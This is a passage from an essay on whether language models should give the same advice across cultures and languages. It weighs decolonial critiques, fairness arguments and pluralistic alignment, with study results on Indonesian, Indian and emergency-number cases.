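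Then five other raters read the two copies' answers to each question, without knowing which copy wrote which, and choose the one they would rather give to a relative. This takes another 250 hours at ten minutes per comparison. If the copies were equally good, one could easily win up to about 56 per cent of the 300 questions by chance, so a smaller share wouldn't show that the extra work helped.

Raters should also mark clumsy or rude Indonesian separately, because people may reject good advice in stiff language and accept foreign advice that reads well. To test cultural knowledge, the team can use an existing quiz such as BLEnD, which includes Indonesia, and report that score separately from how closely the model's advice matches people's.

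## When should a model give the same answer in every culture?

A developer who compares a model's advice with what ten Indonesians would say assumes that the two should match, which not everyone accepts. Some writers see a uniform answer as domination, others see it as fairness, and others want models that can represent several views. They disagree mainly about who has the right to choose the default.

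### Uniform defaults as domination

Scholars use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast formal colonial rule, including habits of judging whose knowledge counts. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that companies continue this pattern when they teach a model one set of values, treat those values as universally correct and give the communities that use the model no way to change them. He thinks goals such as "helpful" and "harmless" hide the problem because they sound impossible to oppose but leave open who receives the help and who decides what counts as harm.

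The argument is strongest on consent. Varshney quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who warned that building AI on a single moral doctrine means "imposing a set of values and judgments on other people who did not agree". Translated alignment data fits this description. An Indonesian reader never agreed to the premises of advice first written in English, and if the translation is fluent, he may not notice them.

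This can happen without bad intentions. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes how datasets, annotation guidelines and software pass on the assumptions of the people who made them. The people who assemble a dataset often also recruit the annotators and write their instructions, so they choose the categories that other people's language has to fit. The paper also reports that, over seven decades, institutions in Western Europe and in former British settler colonies such as the United States always published more than 60 per cent of the research on language technology. Those institutions have been in a position to choose the defaults, but the count doesn't show which values they chose.

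Varshney wants models that communities can afford to retrain on their own values. He draws on Hindu moral thought, which separates duties common to everyone, such as not harming living beings, from duties that depend on a person's situation. For example, a soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle.

The best reply is to ask who speaks for the community, since a country's majority or government can also impose values on people who never agreed to them. Varshney acknowledges critics who object to Hindu society's oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. He also notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify vigilantism and laws against Muslims. He calls this a perversion of decolonial theory, but to condemn it he needs a standard that holds even where local people reject it. The common duties in his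 own tradition could provide one. His argument is therefore much stronger against a single default for family advice than against a shared minimum of rights.

### Uniformity as fairness

The opposing view is that people shouldn't get worse or harsher treatment because of the language they type in. Li and colleagues found that their models judged moral disputes more leniently in Chinese than in English, and they point out that users of different languages may get inconsistent answers without knowing it.

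Medical advice shows why consistent answers matter. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) measured how often a model sent users to an emergency room, with 30 answers for each language and condition. When the prompt named no location, the rate was 30 per cent in English and zero in Hindi. When a sentence was added placing the user in the United States, the rate rose to 73 per cent in Hindi and 97 per cent in Chinese, but only to 40 per cent in English. The paper interprets the small change in English as a sign that the model had already assumed an American user. But even when every user was in the United States, the rate in Chinese was more than twice that in English, and it is hard to think of a cultural difference that would justify this.

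When a model answers differently in different languages, the differences don't necessarily reflect respect for the people who speak them or make the model better adapted to its users. *One Model, Many Morals* found that the link between moral values and models' decisions varied across languages but only partly followed known cultural patterns.

OpenAI has adopted a version of the fairness argument as company policy. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that localizing products such as ChatGPT may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also rules out letting its models enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

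Giving the same answer in every culture can also protect people who disagree with their neighbours. Suppose a young woman in a conservative town asks in Hindi whether she may refuse the husband her parents have chosen. A model that matches local opinion might tell her to obey, while a model with an American default would probably tell her that the choice is hers. She never consented to the values in the training data, but she may not have consented to her neighbours' values either.

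The best argument against giving the same answer in every culture is that a uniform answer isn't neutral. If most alignment data comes from English, making answers consistent is likely to spread the English default to everyone else. A Western default also protects only dissenters who lean Western. An American daughter who wants to quit her job to care for her mother gets little help from a model that keeps telling her to set limits.

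An answer that takes each woman's own wishes seriously would help both of them. A critic such as Varshney could object that putting the individual's wishes first is itself a contested value. But the alternative, siding with the family against the person who asked the model for help, seems harder to defend.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect disagreement among people. The question about the ageing mother illustrates all three.

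An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. For a question x, the window is

W(x) = the set of all answers y that are reasonable for x

An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, for example for safety. For the ageing mother, the model might describe home care, assisted living, moving her in with one child and sharing her care among siblings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views in this way. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

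A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone names. If a user asks for advice that fits her church's teaching, its answer should follow from that teaching.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

probability that the model gives answer y to x ≈ share of the population that gives answer y to x

If 60 per cent of Indonesians would bring the mother to live with a child, the model recommends this about 60 per cent of the time. That is useful for simulating a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but it turns individual advice into a lottery. If the other 40 per cent would hire help, the chance that a random user gets the advice they favour is

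0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Always recommending the majority's choice would suit 60 per cent of users, while describing both options would give nearly everyone an answer that includes their own view.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether post-training moves models away from the variety of human opinion. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in several countries, using a distance score where 0 means the same spread of answers. After post-training, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's distance from the Japanese public rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from the American public rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The two publics were 0.26 apart, about half the post-trained model's distance from either. On this test, post-training moved the model away from both publics by about the same amount, so the change isn't simply Americanization.

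The strongest objection to pluralism is that someone still has to set its limits. For an Overton-pluralistic model, that means deciding which answers are reasonable. If the limits are too wide, the model presents poorly supported claims as equal to well-supported ones. If they are too narrow, it leaves out minorities. For example, if developers included only the views that at least 10 per cent of a country holds, the answer would omit a custom that 2 per cent follow.

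Steerable models can fall back on stereotypes when the named group is broad. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may respond to a group's name without representing its views accurately. Distributional models repeat harmful opinions as often as the target population holds them, and somebody has to choose that population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

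In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI says it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It gives this as a reason its models shouldn't decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. That limit is sensible, but a model that gives advice has to mention some options and leave out others, so OpenAI can't avoid making those choices, though it can explain them publicly.

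### Why not match the national average?

One way to set the limits is to survey a country and match its typical answer. But the language of a prompt doesn't reliably identify the user's country, since Brazil and Portugal share a language. Research on India shows that a person's country can also be a poor predictor of their answer.

Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked five people from each of five Indian regions 611 questions about everyday life, such as what to give new parents. They recorded a regional answer when at least four of the five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and the answer was the same in every region for 52 of them, or about one in twelve of the 611 questions asked.

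The study probably understates agreement, because the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive clothing. They recruited only five people per region, online, so the study can't give precise figures for the whole country. It also left out marriage and family life, so it doesn't show how much regions differ on the advice in the ageing mother example.

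Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 79 questions whose answers vary by region of India. The models had to choose an answer without knowing which region it came from. They picked the Central Indian answer 25 to 46 per cent more often than expected and the North Indian one 14 to 32 per cent more often, while most picked the West and East Indian answers less often. The researchers think this is partly because there is far more text online in Hindi than in other Indian languages. If so, adding native Hindi data could replace an American default with a North Indian one that wouldn't suit Tamil speakers much better.

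Minority customs are even harder. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on twelve cases where a local Indian tradition differs from the dominant one. In one case, a man in an Uttar Pradesh village wants to marry a woman from his own village and caste without upsetting anyone. Local custom requires people to marry outside their village, but all five models approved the match.

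Translating the cases into regional languages reduced the number of correct answers for three of the five models and made no difference for the other two. Adding an instruction to consider the relevant region or tradition raised the accuracy of four of the models, and Llama 3.3 went from 58 to 92 per cent. But the added instructions were strong hints. For the village marriage, the models were told to "take into consideration the exogamy rules of a village in North India". There were also only twelve cases, so each one changes a model's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

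A model can get credit for cultural knowledge by repeating a stereotype. One of the twelve cases concerns sexual customs among the Kotas, a small community in the Nilgiri Hills, and one of its two sources is an article from 1938. Chhikara and colleagues say they used older sources because recent research on such traditions is scarce, though they also consulted sociologists. A model that attributed these customs to every Kota family would still score well on the case, whether or not the families still follow them.

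Models can avoid some of these problems by describing a custom without recommending it. The man in Uttar Pradesh needs to know that his elders may object, because he asked how to avoid upsetting them. The same warning would help a man who intends to marry even if his elders object, but advice to obey them would not.

### Three test questions

The positions agree about some questions more than others. The table shows which differences each would keep.

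| Question | Uniform defaults as domination | Uniformity as fairness | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which number should I call in an emergency? | Differs by place | Differs by place, but not by language | Differs by place; there is one correct answer for each |
| Should a married couple live with their parents? | The community sets the default | The facts and safety advice stay the same | The model gives several views, or the one the user names |
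| Should a persecuted minority have equal rights? | Disputed, because some writers distrust universal declarations of rights | The same answer everywhere | The same answer, if developers rule out persecution |

Emergency numbers should vary by country, but chatbots often give everyone the same one. *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, from Wroclaw Medical University, found that most of the chatbots tested gave American numbers. Even when they had the user's location, only just over half gave the right one. Scienceline, apparently covering the same study, reports that 29 chatbots were tested and none responded adequately.

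A Spanish speaker needs to call 112 in Madrid but 911 in Mexico City or Miami, so a model can't safely infer the emergency number from the user's language. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), which studied questions that depend on national rules, recommends asking users where they are or briefly covering several countries. It also warns that too many questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. In an emergency, asking also takes time, so it would be better to list the numbers for the most likely countries first and then ask where the user is.

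Developers can test for this kind of error. The grading rules in *WildSEEK* (2026) penalise an answer that presents American laws, agencies or prices as the norm when the question gives no sign of an American setting, unless the answer clearly tells the user that the information is American.

The positions differ most on the question about the couple. Suppose a man in Kerala asks in Malayalam whether he and his wife should move out of her mother's house. A model that defaults to American norms might assume that couples should eventually move out. One that defaults to the norms of most Indian families might treat the arrangement as a sign of trouble, because a wife usually moves in with her husband's family. Among the Nayyars of Kerala, however, a wife traditionally stays at her mother's house after marriage. All five models recognised this custom in Chhikara and colleagues' test, where the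 prompt named both the community and the state.

A good answer would treat both living arrangements as normal and ask why the man is thinking of moving. It could then discuss money, privacy, childcare and what his wife and her mother expect, using local rents and laws. The approach could be the same in every language, though couples would reach different decisions. Some critics of uniform defaults would still object that this treats a family matter as the couple's choice. If a user asks for advice based on his community's customs, the model should be able to give it. If someone in the house is violent, the model should put the victim's safety first in every country.

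Matching local opinion does the most harm on the question about the minority. If 70 per cent of a country's people think that members of a religious minority shouldn't be allowed to vote, a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat this view in about 70 per cent of its answers, including its answers to members of that minority. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting such a model to reasonable answers. But if "reasonable" means that a significant part of the population agrees, a view held by 70 per cent counts as reasonable, so the limit has to be based on something other than the survey.

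Varshney criticises Anthropic for including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the principles for its Claude models, because he considers the Declaration a form of moral universalism with a colonial side. Even if he is right about its history, making local exceptions to these rights would harm the people with the least power to influence local opinion. That is a strong reason for a model to give the same answer about their rights everywhere, and the common duty not to harm others also supports this.

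Some of the answer should still depend on the country. If the law denies the minority the vote, the model should explain this accurately without endorsing it, because a user who is wrong about the law could get into danger. It should also be able to identify local organisations that can help and words that are insults there. OpenAI's promise to disclose legally required omissions is only a partial safeguard. If a government bans information about a support group, a member of the minority would learn from the notice that something is missing, but not how to find the group.
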